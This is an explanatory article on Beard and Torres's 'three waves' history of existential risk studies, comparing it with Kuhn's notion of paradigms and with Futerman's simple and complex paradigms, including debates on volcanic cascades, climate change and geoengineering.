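# The "three waves" account of the history of existential risk studies

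## What the three-waves account claims

The three-waves account is a history of existential risk studies, the academic field concerned with human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. In *Ripples on the great sea of life*, Beard and Torres (2020) argue that the field emerged only in this century and has produced three "waves" of research. The first grew out of transhumanism, the second out of effective altruism and longtermism, and the third out of contact with other disciplines, including disaster studies and environmental science.

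Researchers also call the field "existential risk research" or "existential risk mitigation". In the broadest use of the term, an existential risk is a risk of human extinction, civilisational collapse or a comparable catastrophe; narrower definitions differ from wave to wave. The usual candidates include asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial intelligence. Much of the work comes from a few university institutes, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to the UK Parliament, describes the centre's mission as to study and mitigate risks that could lead to extinction or collapse.

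Transhumanism is the view that humanity should use technology to go beyond its biological limits. Its supporters hope to enhance thought, emotion and healthy lifespan, perhaps enough to create a new, "posthuman" species. A community with these aims formed in the late 1980s and 1990s, helped by the internet. People who expect a great deal from enhancement technologies have a strong reason to ask how they could lead to catastrophe. For example, gene editing that might slow ageing might also help someone build a pathogen.

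Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. It took shape after the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, an organisation for people who want to give a significant part of their income to effective charities. Its members at first concentrated on global poverty, especially tropical diseases such as malaria, but some began to doubt that this was the best use of their money. One alternative was longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists argue that if people count equally whenever they live, and most of the people who will ever live have yet to be born, then anyone who wants to help as many people as possible should attend to the future, which extinction would remove. Effective altruists need not accept this argument, and those who do need not be transhumanists, so Beard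 and Torres can treat effective altruism and transhumanism as sources of different waves.

Beard is a researcher at the Cambridge centre. Torres, who wrote as Phil Torres in 2020, held a post at Case Western Reserve University when the essay was reprinted in 2024. The reprint, Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), opens *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which Beard edited with Tom Hobson. The reprint's history still ends in 2020, although a few of its notes cite later work. Beard and Hobson (2024) present the chapters that directly follow it as attempts to build on, or to challenge, the legacy it describes. The title comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote that wars, epidemics and other past disasters were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", since none of them had determined humanity's long-term fate.

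### Waves as paradigms

By a wave Beard and Torres mean a research paradigm, a term they take from Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science. They gloss it as a set of concepts and practices, and they distinguish one paradigm from another on four points:

1. Definitions of key terms. Some researchers reserve "existential risk" for extinction, while others include any permanent loss of humanity's potential.
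2. Motivating values. One person may care about extinction because of the people it would kill, another because of all the lives that would never begin.
3. Classificatory systems. Risks can go into groups by their cause, by their outcome, or by the part of society that fails.
4. Methodologies. These include surveys of experts, estimates of probability and models of connected systems.

These criteria apply to individual works, so a reader can use them to place a given paper in a wave. But a paper might share its values with one wave and its methods with another, and Beard and Torres give no rule for deciding which criterion counts most. The grouping is therefore rough, as they acknowledge when they speak of "roughly combining" scholars' work into waves.

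Kuhn's account in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is stricter and concerns sciences such as physics and chemistry. He held that scientists in a mature field share theories, instruments and standards most of the time, and use them to solve puzzles they expect to be soluble. He called this "normal science", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares it to doing a crossword or a jigsaw. Scientists ignore anomalies or explain them away for as long as they can, but when enough troublesome ones accumulate, the field loses confidence and enters a crisis. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm displaces the old one. Kuhn thought the two paradigms would be incompatible, so that accepting Einstein's physics means admitting that Newton's was wrong. He also thought them partly "incommensurable", meaning that each side judges by its own paradigm's standards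 and no neutral measure can settle the choice.

Readers complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely, and one sympathetic critic counted at least twenty-two senses. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced these to two. In the narrow sense, a paradigm is an "exemplar", a solved problem such as the motion of a ball on an inclined plane, from which students learn how to tackle others. In the wide sense, it is the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a scientific community shares. Beard and Torres's four criteria belong with the wide sense, but they match it only loosely. Their motivating values are mostly moral ones, about whose welfare matters and why anybody should study extinction, while Kuhn chiefly discussed standards for judging theories, such as accuracy, consistency and simplicity.

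Beard and Torres sort ideas and publications into waves by content. Kuhn came to think that a historian should first find the community, from its conferences, draft manuscripts, correspondence and citations, and only then ask what its members have in common. He wrote that a paradigm governs "a group of practitioners" before it governs a subject matter. Beard and Torres offer no citation analysis or survey of researchers to show that the people behind each wave read, train and talk to one another.

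The three-waves account differs most from Kuhn's in not claiming that any wave has replaced another. In Kuhn's revolutions, a new paradigm replaces an old one in whole or in part. Beard and Torres leave open whether longtermism will last, but they describe no crisis in which an earlier wave broke down. In Kuhn's scheme, this resembles an immature field, in which several schools study one subject with different procedures and assumptions. By 1969 he accepted that such schools have paradigms too, which is partly compatible with Beard and Torres's use of the word. But he expected competition between schools to end quickly, ordinarily with a single survivor, whereas Beard and Torres welcome the variety and want the field to diversify further. The safest reading of their "paradigm" is a broad style of research, without Kuhn's theory of revolutions.

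### Why the history starts in 2002

For Beard and Torres, the founding document is *Existential Risks*, which Bostrom published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in March 2002, while he was at Yale. The paper covers nuclear holocaust alongside nanotechnology and machine intelligence because, Bostrom argued, accelerating technology might be bringing humanity to a critical phase. He established the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

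Beard and Torres give two reasons for starting with Bostrom. First, he treated existential risk as a single subject, whereas earlier writers had tended to take up one threat or scenario at a time. Second, earlier work dealt with extinction and collapse, while Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either destroy intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Humanity could therefore survive an existential catastrophe, for example if civilisation collapsed and could never recover, or if it stopped developing well short of what it might have become.

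Beard and Torres call what came before "prehistory" and divide it into two strands. The earlier strand is fiction. Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville published a novel about the last man in 1805, Byron imagined a lifeless Earth in his 1816 poem "Darkness", and Mary Shelley described a plague that wipes out humanity in *The Last Man* (1826). H. G. Wells later wrote both novels and essays on extinction. Beard and Torres think these works drew attention to the long-term future but had limited scientific value, because storytellers choose gripping disasters over likely ones. The other strand comes from scientists alarmed by developments in their own fields. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and the *Bulletin* introduced its Doomsday Clock two years later. In 1955, Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and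 others warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Rachel Carson wrote on pesticides, the Club of Rome on the limits to growth, and Carl Sagan and his colleagues, in 1983, on the "nuclear winter" that soot from burning cities could bring. These scientists established that catastrophe was a real possibility. Beard and Torres say they usually did so by tracing one simple chain from a cause to a disaster, such as from nuclear war to firestorms to soot in the stratosphere to famine. The new field inherited this cause-by-cause approach to studying risks, which Beard and Torres call "etiological".

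Of the two arguments for the date, the one from breadth is weaker, and Beard and Torres supply the evidence against it. Isaac Asimov surveyed a range of possible catastrophes in a non-fiction book of 1979, and the philosopher John Leslie published a general study of human extinction in 1996. The argument from the definition is stronger. Sagan had estimated in 1983 that 500 trillion people might yet live if humanity lasted another ten million years. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued a year later that the gap between losing 99 per cent of humanity and losing all of it is far greater than the gap between losing 1 per cent and losing 99, because total extinction ends the human story. Both counted the loss of humanity's future, as Bostrom later would, but Beard and Torres reply that they were concerned with extinction and left out catastrophes that people survive.

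The 2002 starting date marks when the concept of existential risk appeared, which can be before or after people began working on the subject. Beard and Torres place the cosmologist Martin Rees among the concerned scientists of the field's prehistory, though the book they have in mind, *Our Final Century*, came out in 2003. When Beard and Bronson (2023) told the story through the people who tried to avert such threats, in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, they went back seventy-five years. That earlier start suits a history of efforts to prevent catastrophe, while 2002 suits a history of research organised around the idea of existential risk.

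### Sequence, typology or progress

Beard and Torres claim only that grouping the work into waves tells "an interesting and useful story" and helps to explain how the field developed. They do not claim that the waves represent "cohesive social groups or schools of thought". They note that many scholars have passed between several of the waves and would not necessarily say that their outlook had changed much. Nor do they mean that the waves "have succeeded or replaced each other".

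Even with those limits, a reader could take the account as a sequence in time, a typology of approaches, or a story of progress.

Beard and Torres describe waves that began in order but overlapped, so the text does not support reading them as separate periods, each with its own dominant approach. They place the first, transhumanist wave in the 2000s, link the second to the growth of effective altruism after 2009, and cite a 2014 paper as an early example of the third. They add that the second wave built on the first and that most first-wave researchers embraced it. By their account, effective altruists with longtermist convictions still made up a large portion of the field by 2020, perhaps a majority, while the third wave grew alongside them.

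The typology has the best support, since the four criteria distinguish approaches and none of them involves a date. But it doesn't divide neatly into three. Beard and Torres introduce four groups of paradigms, counting the prehistory as one, while their conclusion names only two dominant paradigms, the longtermism of effective altruists, which they trace back to the earlier futurist work, and the systems-based analysis of the third wave. On that last description, the transhumanist wave looks more like a precursor to longtermism than a separate approach.

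They come closest to ruling out the reading that the waves represent progress. They say that both dominant paradigms offer valuable insights, and their disclaimer about replacement also counts against that reading. But the way they tell the history slightly favors it. Their sections on the first two waves end with what constrained the research, including moral commitments that most people do not share, while the section on the third, to which they say they belong, ends with lessons for the whole field. They call that wave's ideas about priorities "more nuanced" and its concepts for assessing risk "increasingly sophisticated". Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, describes the field's transformation as "a natural result of previous developments". None of this amounts to an argument that later work is better, and the history itself does not provide one.

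Beard and Torres hope to show that claims which seem disparate, or even contradictory, can be "complementary perspectives on a common problem", and so to help existential risk studies remain a coherent field while it diversifies. In their 2020 abstract, they also speak of helping researchers understand their own and their colleagues' work more critically. The hope of showing that claims are complementary is in tension with their conclusion, where they call the two dominant paradigms "in many ways incompatible". Both statements can be true only if the first refers to methods and the second to values. Researchers can combine methods fairly easily. For example, an estimate of how often large volcanoes erupt is useful to someone modelling how food supplies would fail afterwards, whatever either researcher believes about future generations. Values are harder to combine because they help to decide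 which risks receive money and attention, and Beard and Torres propose no way of settling disagreements about them.

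## What separates the three waves

On Beard and Torres's four criteria, the third wave differs considerably from the first two, which have much in common. Researchers in both earlier waves treat the loss of humanity's future as the main harm and mostly study risks one at a time. The differences between the waves are less clear-cut in the literature than in the table.

| | First wave | Second wave | Third wave |
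|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of potential | Loss of a large fraction of expected value | No agreed definition; one proposal is the crossing of a damaging threshold in human systems |
| Values | Total utilitarianism and transhumanism | Doing the most good, often through longtermism | Several moral views, with less interest in maximising future value |
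| Classification | By outcome: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers | By priority: importance, neglectedness and tractability | By critical system, vulnerability and exposure |
| Methods | Cause-by-cause study and anthropic reasoning | Expected-value calculations and Bayesian estimates | Analysis of connected systems, across disciplines |

### The first wave: losing a posthuman future

In 2002, Bostrom defined existential risk by sorting risks on two scales, scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which may be one person, a local population or all of humanity. Intensity is either "endurable" or "terminal", and a terminal harm kills its victims or permanently cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, so whether a global disaster qualifies depends largely on whether humanity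 could recover. Bostrom classed a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable, however horrible, because people could eventually rebuild.

To say that humanity has lost its potential, one needs some idea of what that potential was. Bostrom's idea was transhumanist, as his four kinds of existential disaster make plain:

- Bangs: intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, such as a nuclear war or the release of an engineered virus.
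- Crunches: people survive but never become posthuman, perhaps because they have used up the resources they would need to rebuild after a collapse.
- Shrieks: a posthuman world arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable, for example under a lasting world tyranny.
- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation slowly loses the things people value, for example because competition drives out every activity that isn't productive.

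Three of Bostrom's four categories of existential risk refer to posthumanity, so they are of little use to anyone who doesn't care whether humans become posthuman. One of the three, "crunches", includes "technological arrest", in which the technology for becoming posthuman proves too difficult to develop. Bostrom would count this as an existential disaster even if the world remained peaceful and comfortable.

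The other value Beard and Torres find in this wave is total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest total well-being, so additional happy lives count as a gain. On this view, the size of the future matters enormously. Beard and Torres cite a 2003 paper in which Bostrom supposed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has 10<sup>13</sup> stars and that each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, for a total of 10<sup>23</sup> people per century. They also cite the philosopher Jan Narveson, who replied to such reasoning that utilitarians should want to make people happy but be neutral about creating more happy people.

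Bostrom was more cautious in his 2002 paper than the label "total utilitarian" suggests. He wrote that the harm of an existential disaster is greater if we count future generations, and that how much greater depends on how much we discount benefits to them. He left open whether a "desirable" future should be one that is good for people already alive. He proposed "Maxipok", the rule of maximising the probability of an okay outcome, meaning one without an existential disaster, but he called it a rule of thumb because there are other moral objectives. Total utilitarianism gives a strong reason to follow Maxipok, but one can accept both the rule and his definition of existential risk without being a total utilitarian.

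The first wave adopted the concerned scientists' cause-by-cause approach and looked for a link to break in each causal chain. Beard and Torres point out that this works only if there are few chains and they are simple enough to model. The first wave also used a newer method, anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that we exist to make observations. According to the doomsday argument, for example, if each of us is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, then extinction is probably nearer than we think. Bostrom argued that the doomsday argument does not apply to our actual situation. He put more trust in a related warning that humanity's long survival is weak evidence that the world is safe, because only survivors can look back.

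### The second wave: expected value and new money

Effective altruists wanted to decide how to allocate budgets, so they compared causes by how important, neglected and tractable they were, with tractability meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Beard and Torres credit this test to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The most likely catastrophe doesn't necessarily rank highest under the test. Many longtermists prioritised the safety of advanced AI partly because few people were working on it compared with nuclear security or climate change. The test ranks problems but doesn't sort them into kinds, so the second wave offers rather little classification compared with Bostrom's four categories.

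The test is based on expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) used it in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* to redefine an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...".

According to Beard and Torres, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a new definition of existential catastrophe because Bostrom's could not deal properly with a global tyranny that eventually collapses and lets humanity continue. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's own argument is a little different and uses two examples of tyranny. In the first, the tyranny lasts for thousands of years with no chance of escape, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and nobody survives. This example counts against defining existential catastrophe as extinction, since most of the damage was done long before the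 eruption, but it fits Bostrom's definition well. In the second, people have a slight chance of escape, and it is unclear whether his definition applies. If we call the regime's arrival an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. If we don't call it one, we leave out exactly the kind of event we ought to prevent.

An example with invented numbers shows how expected value helps. Suppose that a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and people were sure of a free future before the regime arrived. If the chance of escape is 2 per cent, the regime's arrival cuts expected value from 100 to 2, which is an existential catastrophe even if people later escape. If they do escape, expected value returns to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such a large gain an "existential eucatastrophe", using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for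 the better. But if the regime had a 95 per cent chance of collapsing within a decade, its arrival would reduce expected value only to 95. That loss is probably too small to be an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom had likewise classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years as endurable.

The two definitions therefore differ mainly where recovery is possible but unlikely. But the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that the two are equivalent in theory on the best understanding of "potential", though she does not claim to have a watertight argument. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also let "value" stand for whatever we care about, so a person could use their definition without being a utilitarian, a transhumanist or an effective altruist. The definitions are therefore not much use for telling the first two waves apart.

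The waves differ more in their methods. Cotton-Barratt and Ord meant objective probabilities, but Beard and Torres associate the second wave with Bayesian probability, which treats a probability as a degree of belief. Bayesians can assign a probability to any event, however little they know about it, and revise it as evidence comes in. Researchers therefore surveyed experts, built simple models or published their own best guesses. This approach was not wholly new, since Bostrom had written in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25 per cent.

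Such estimates can lead to startling conclusions when the stakes are large enough. Beard and Torres quote a later calculation in which Bostrom imagined a future containing 10<sup>54</sup> years of life. If that figure has a 1 per cent chance of being right, reducing existential risk by 10<sup>-20</sup> is worth 10<sup>32</sup> years of life in expectation, far more than everyone now alive will live in total. Some people take this as proof that existential risk matters more than anything else, while others take it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. By the same logic, you should give your wallet to a stranger who promises you a vast amount of happiness in exchange, even if you are nearly certain that he is lying. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging".

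Beard and Torres think effective altruism's most significant contribution was perhaps its resources. Money and advice from the movement supported existing organisations, such as the Future of Humanity Institute, and helped found new ones, including the Cambridge centre in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014 and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2016.

In the 2023 afterword, Beard made this growth the main feature of the second wave. The afterword describes a first wave with shared commitments to utilitarianism, transhumanism and Bayesian reasoning. Growing awareness of the scale of the problem, and a wish to attract more resources, then led to rapid expansion in the 2010s. This produced a second wave with "a far weaker set of assumptions", whose researchers wanted to reach a wider audience and identify the most urgent priorities. Bayesian reasoning is now part of the first wave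 instead of the second, and the passage doesn't mention effective altruism.

The two descriptions of the second wave partly agree, because dropping transhumanism as a requirement did weaken the field's assumptions. But the 2020 description gives the wave a definite moral outlook and way of calculating, while the 2023 description gives it mostly new institutions. If the 2023 description is right, the second wave is hardly a paradigm, because the four criteria all concern ideas. That description has the advantage of explaining where the third wave came from, since the new centres hired ecologists, lawyers and earth scientists who had no particular reason to share the founders' views.

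### The third wave: systems that fail together

Researchers in the third wave stopped classifying each risk by its main cause. They treat catastrophe as something that can emerge from connected systems, through feedback and through failures that cascade from one system to others. They have not agreed on a definition of existential risk. According to Beard and Torres, many are content to name an outcome, such as "human extinction", or to use the broader term "global catastrophic risk". Published definitions of that term range from serious damage to well-being around the world to the death of about a tenth of humanity.

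The risk researcher Seth Baum and the earth system modeller Itsuki Handoh tried to define global catastrophic risk precisely in *Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (2014). They started from the idea that society should stay at a safe distance from thresholds beyond which the planet's natural systems would change state. Because nobody knows exactly where these thresholds lie, Baum and Handoh proposed that policymakers choose an acceptable probability of crossing one and set the limit to match. They added a threshold for human systems and defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of crossing it. Baum (2018) describes such a catastrophe as one that exceeds the resilience of global civilisation.

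A disaster for nature may not be a disaster for humanity, depending on how well people could adapt. For example, phosphorus from fertiliser washes into rivers and seas, where it lowers the oxygen in the water, and in the worst case most ocean life would die. In *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2014) calls this a major environmental harm but thinks civilisation might get by without seafood, and that the worst case probably cannot happen for thousands of years. Nobody has established the point at which environmental damage would become a disaster for humanity. Beard and Torres admire the framework but admit that researchers have developed it little and applied it only informally.

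*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into three parts: a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or mitigate it. In an asteroid scenario, the food supply fails for lack of sunlight, dust from the impact spreads through the atmosphere, and people lack the means to deflect the asteroid. This breakdown reveals similarities between risks with different causes. An asteroid, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight for years, so ways of producing food without it would help after any of them. Avin and colleagues concede that covering several risks doesn't by itself make a policy a priority, since probability, cost and effectiveness matter too. Weighing these factors requires the kind of comparison that effective altruists make.

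*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) borrows its terms from disaster studies. The hazard is what does the harm, the vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and the exposure is the contact between the two. An earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are a vulnerability, and building them in an earthquake zone creates the exposure. Liu and colleagues write existential risk as the product of all three. They don't put numbers into the formula, but because the factors are multiplied, reducing any one of them reduces the risk, even if the hazard itself is beyond anyone's control.

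Liu and colleagues also sort vulnerabilities by how far people are responsible for them. Some come with being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from failing to act (the lack of an adequate warning system for supervolcanoes), from acting carelessly (a centralised electricity grid) or from a deliberate choice. A state that keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning, for example, accepts some danger of accidental war to deter its enemies. They worry that if governments deal only with spectacular hazards, they will feel safe while society remains fragile. They allow one exception, a physics experiment that destroys the whole region of space around the Earth. Sturdier institutions would make no difference in that case, and the only defence would be to prevent it.

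Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and a researcher in philosophy and public policy, connects the risks that researchers study with the values they hold. According to Beard and Torres, she argues that the field has favoured "sexy" risks, which begin suddenly, fit neatly into one discipline and involve impressive technology. "Unsexy" risks build up slowly, cross many disciplines and come from ordinary behaviour, such as having children and earning a living. Her examples include soil erosion, water scarcity and overpopulation. Kuhlemann thinks that a catastrophe would be bad because of what it did to living people, not because of the future lives it prevented. On that view, killing most of humanity is nearly as bad as killing everyone, so there is much less reason to focus only on extinction.

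She replaces one account of the harm with another, so her own position is not pluralist. The wave as a whole is ethically pluralist, since some of its researchers reject the aim of maximising future value and others merely do without it. Beard and Torres describe one attempt to set priorities on that basis, by asking how widely a risk would be felt, how soon it will arrive and whether civilisation can avoid facing it. They call this account more descriptive than the effective altruists' notion of importance. But somebody still has to make a moral judgement about how much a wide but distant risk counts against a narrower one that is already here.

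### One eruption in three waves

A hypothetical eruption illustrates how the three waves differ. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991 with a score of 6 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which measures eruption size and goes up to 8. Suppose a volcano near the Luzon Strait, between the Philippines and Taiwan, had an eruption of the same size today. The answers for the first two waves apply their general methods to this example.

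A first-wave researcher would ask whether the eruption could wipe out humanity or permanently prevent a posthuman future. It almost certainly could not, given how quickly the world recovered from Pinatubo. Bostrom left even supervolcanoes off his list of bangs because he thought them too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. The researcher would recommend helping the victims as after any other disaster, and directing existential risk research towards nanotechnology, engineered viruses and AI.

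A second-wave researcher would try to estimate the probability that the eruption sets off a permanent collapse. If that probability were one in ten million and better preparation would halve it, the preparation would save one part in twenty million of the future's expected value. A longtermist may consider that well worth it, but would then ask whether the same money could achieve more against engineered pandemics, and would probably conclude that it could.

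The third-wave paper *Global Catastrophic Risk From Low Magnitude Volcanic Eruptions* (Mani, Tzachor and Cole, 2024; first appeared in 2021) discusses the Luzon Strait directly. It identifies the strait as one of seven "pinch points" where important infrastructure is crowded together near active volcanoes. Ships use the strait to pass between the South China Sea and the Philippine Sea, and at least 17 submarine cables run through the area. An eruption could close the shipping route and cause underwater landslides that cut the cables. In 2006, landslides after an earthquake cut nine of them. Hong Kong lost up to 80 per cent of its communications capacity, financial markets suffered, and eleven ships took 49 days to complete the repairs.

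In Liu and colleagues' terms, the landslide is the hazard, the bundle of cables in its path is the exposure, and the dependence of banks and businesses on those cables is the vulnerability. Nobody can stop the eruption, but companies could lay cables along other routes. Mani and colleagues recommend mapping how such systems depend on one another, drawing up event trees of possible failures, and making the systems less fragile before a volcano erupts.

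Their best evidence that location can matter more than size is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which closed European airspace and cost the world economy about $5 billion. Pinatubo's eruption was a hundred times larger but cost only about $740 million in 2021 prices. In a statement published by CSER, the Cambridge centre, Mani accepts that a colossal eruption could destroy the world but considers a cascade from a smaller one more probable.

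The evidence for disruption is good, but the evidence for catastrophe is much thinner. The largest loss Mani and colleagues cite is up to $7.63 trillion over five years, from a modelled eruption of Mount Rainier, near Seattle. That is less than 2 per cent of world output over such a period. They trace how one failure might lead to another, but don't estimate how likely any of these cascades is to end in collapse. They can still call the result a global catastrophic risk because they use the term for any event that might damage human welfare on a global scale. Bostrom put even major global recessions among the endurable risks, so he could accept everything they say about the cables and still deny that the eruption poses an existential risk.

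## Futerman's simple and complex paradigms and the call for pluralism

In *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, Gideon Futerman (2022) divided the field into two paradigms instead of three waves, and said very little about its history. The text is the script of a talk he gave at EAGxRotterdam, an effective altruism conference, and he posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 November 2022. According to CSER, his own research was mainly about how solar geoengineering might raise or lower existential risk. He told effective altruists, who in his view dominated the field, that they relied on a "simple" paradigm, neglected a "complex" one, and ought to support both.

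Researchers in the simple paradigm list the main hazards and work on those they judge most important, neglected and tractable. Their tools include forecasts, toy models, thought experiments and step-by-step accounts of how a hazard could kill everyone. Researchers in the complex paradigm look for thresholds, feedback and cascades in connected systems. They think vulnerabilities, exposures and people's responses may matter as much as hazards.

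The simple paradigm therefore includes both the first wave's cause-by-cause approach and the second wave's way of ranking causes, while the complex paradigm closely matches the third wave's methods. In the discussion below the talk, Futerman relied on some of the same papers that Beard and Torres count as third-wave work, including Avin and colleagues' classification and Baum and Handoh's framework.

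The match is much looser for values, which Futerman mostly leaves aside. He defines existential risk broadly, to include collapse as well as extinction. But he ends with a longtermist concern, warning that a field without pluralism would "risk trillions of future lives". A total utilitarian could accept everything he says about method.

Futerman calls the simple approach a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, and also "the Newtonian physics of existential risk studies". He means that it is incomplete but not wrong, and that it makes progress easier. Kuhn used Newton to make nearly the opposite point, but Futerman, like Beard and Torres, doesn't expect one paradigm to replace the other.

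Futerman's evidence that the simple paradigm dominates is mostly about how people organise their work. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord sorts risks into natural, anthropogenic and future ones and estimates each hazard separately. A summer fellowship in Cambridge grouped its fellows by hazard. The conference's app let people list an interest in AI, nuclear security, climate change or biosecurity, but not in vulnerabilities or systemic risk. This is decent evidence of habit, though people may categorise risks separately without believing that the risks are separate. David Manheim, a risk researcher who commented on the talk, thought Futerman was addressing people who already agreed with him, since those who work on existential risk know how complicated it is, while newcomers to the Forum often don't.

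### The argument

Futerman's case for pluralism runs roughly as follows:

1. The world's food, finance, trade, politics and climate are tightly connected.
2. In such a world, a modest hazard can set off a cascade that ends in catastrophe.
3. Researchers who rank hazards separately will miss much of this risk.
4. The evidence is too sparse to show that any one method is right.
5. The field should therefore fund several methods, including some that individual funders expect to lead nowhere.

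Connections between global systems don't obviously make them fragile, since a country that can import food is safer from a bad harvest than one that can't. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim makes the more careful claim that a certain type of complexity leads to fragility. He adds that scenarios with a specific source get more attention because they are easier to picture.

As examples of cascades, Futerman cites the 2008 financial crisis, the ship that got stuck in the Suez Canal and Mani's work on volcanoes. In each case the harm spread well beyond where it began, but none came close to ending civilisation. He also notes that smaller hazards are more common than large ones. If a giant eruption happened once in 20,000 years and had a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation, while a moderate one happened every 50 years, moderate eruptions would be the greater danger as long as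 more than one in 4,000 of them destroyed civilisation. Observing 4,000 moderate eruptions would take about 200,000 years, so the historical record is too short to show whether the true rate is higher or lower than that.

Futerman argues that the line between direct and indirect risks breaks down, which is a problem for anyone who defends separate rankings by saying that researchers already count indirect effects. He imagines a deadly pandemic that can spread only because of international trade. Governments cut transport in response, and this combines with climate change to cause famines around the world. Humanity would have survived either the disease or the famines alone, but the two together cause extinction. It is hard to say which was the direct risk. Dividing the blame is also hard, because preventing either one would have prevented extinction. Each could therefore be responsible for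 all of it, and the shares would add up to more than 100%.

This is a good objection to adding up hazards as if they were independent, but it doesn't rule out ranking. A funder can still ask how much a given project would reduce the overall risk, however many causes there are. Futerman would reply that nobody can work out the answer in such a complicated system. He prefers "foresight" to forecasting. In foresight, people explore a range of possible futures without putting probabilities on them. He also suggests making the whole system more resilient and staying behind thresholds that nobody has crossed. But he admits that sometimes every option is dangerous, in which case such caution gives no guidance.

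### Climate change

In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 0.1 per cent. Futerman objects that Ord considered a single mechanism, heat making the world uninhabitable. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, considered a different one, the collapse of global agriculture. John Halstead, who had written a long report on climate change, did consider indirect effects but, according to Futerman, concluded that climate change is neither a direct existential risk nor a major contributor to the risks that are. Futerman thinks the main danger is that failures of food, water and the economy could coincide and make each other worse, leaving people less able to cope with whatever came next.

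When Halstead asked for a number, Futerman said he didn't think "existential risk due to X" really exists, but estimated that climate change adds from less than 0.01 to 2 percentage points to the overall risk. He put the overall risk at 0.01 to 10 per cent, and had little confidence in such figures.

Ord's 0.1 per cent falls within the range Futerman gave for climate change, so the two estimates don't conflict. Much of the apparent gap between Ord and Futerman comes from their different definitions. Ord explained in a comment that his figure covers only the loss of almost all of humanity's long-term potential. He thought there was something like a 1 per cent chance that climate change would cause a deep collapse of civilisation, usually followed by recovery, and he regarded climate change as more of a "risk factor" than a direct risk.

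Halstead's disagreement with Futerman is more substantial. He argued that when economists use models to add up the effects of warming on farming, sea level and so on, they find that world output would be about 1 to 5 per cent lower than without climate change, and that people would still be richer than they are today. Futerman answered that these models work best near present conditions and do badly at the extremes, which are what matter for existential risk. Halstead accepted that they miss some tipping points. But he noted that some models now include research on 5°C of warming, and he couldn't see how the missing tipping points would turn a loss of 5 per cent into a collapse.

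He also argued that Futerman's reasoning proves too much. Badly priced water, poor monetary policy and antimicrobial resistance have economic costs similar to those of climate change. If costs of that size can cascade into catastrophe, the world faces so many potential catastrophes that doom is almost certain, and it is surprising that civilisation has lasted this long. Deaths from weather disasters have fallen sharply over the past century, which suggests that societies have become more resilient. Futerman replied that the economy has been highly globalised for only a few decades, so if the chance of such a cascade were 5 per cent per century, nobody should expect to have seen one yet.

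That reply explains why the absence of a catastrophe doesn't refute him, but it isn't evidence for the 5 per cent. The dispute is largely about the burden of proof. Futerman holds that, where extinction is at stake, claiming that something will not contribute to it requires more evidence than claiming that it plausibly could. Halstead wanted a pathway to catastrophe, and in his last comment, in January 2023, he was still asking for an example of a cascade that would lead to one. Futerman had referred him to papers that describe such cascades, but had also said that Halstead expected pathways to be more fully worked out than the subject allows. Both thought that climate change was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they disagreed about whether anyone could be confident that the chance was tiny.

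### Geoengineering and nuclear winter

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back to space, for example by spraying aerosols into the stratosphere. By limiting warming, it might reduce the risk that Futerman sees in climate change. But it might also raise tensions between great powers, and it would tie the climate more closely to politics. If the spraying stopped, temperatures would rise rapidly, which researchers call "termination shock".

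Futerman thinks another catastrophe would be the most plausible reason for the spraying to stop. Baum calls this a "double catastrophe". Futerman examined one version, in which a nuclear war fills the stratosphere with soot while geoengineering is under way. He found it very unclear whether geoengineering would make the effects worse, and thought it would probably moderate them slightly. This is plausible because soot cools the planet, while ending the spraying warms it.

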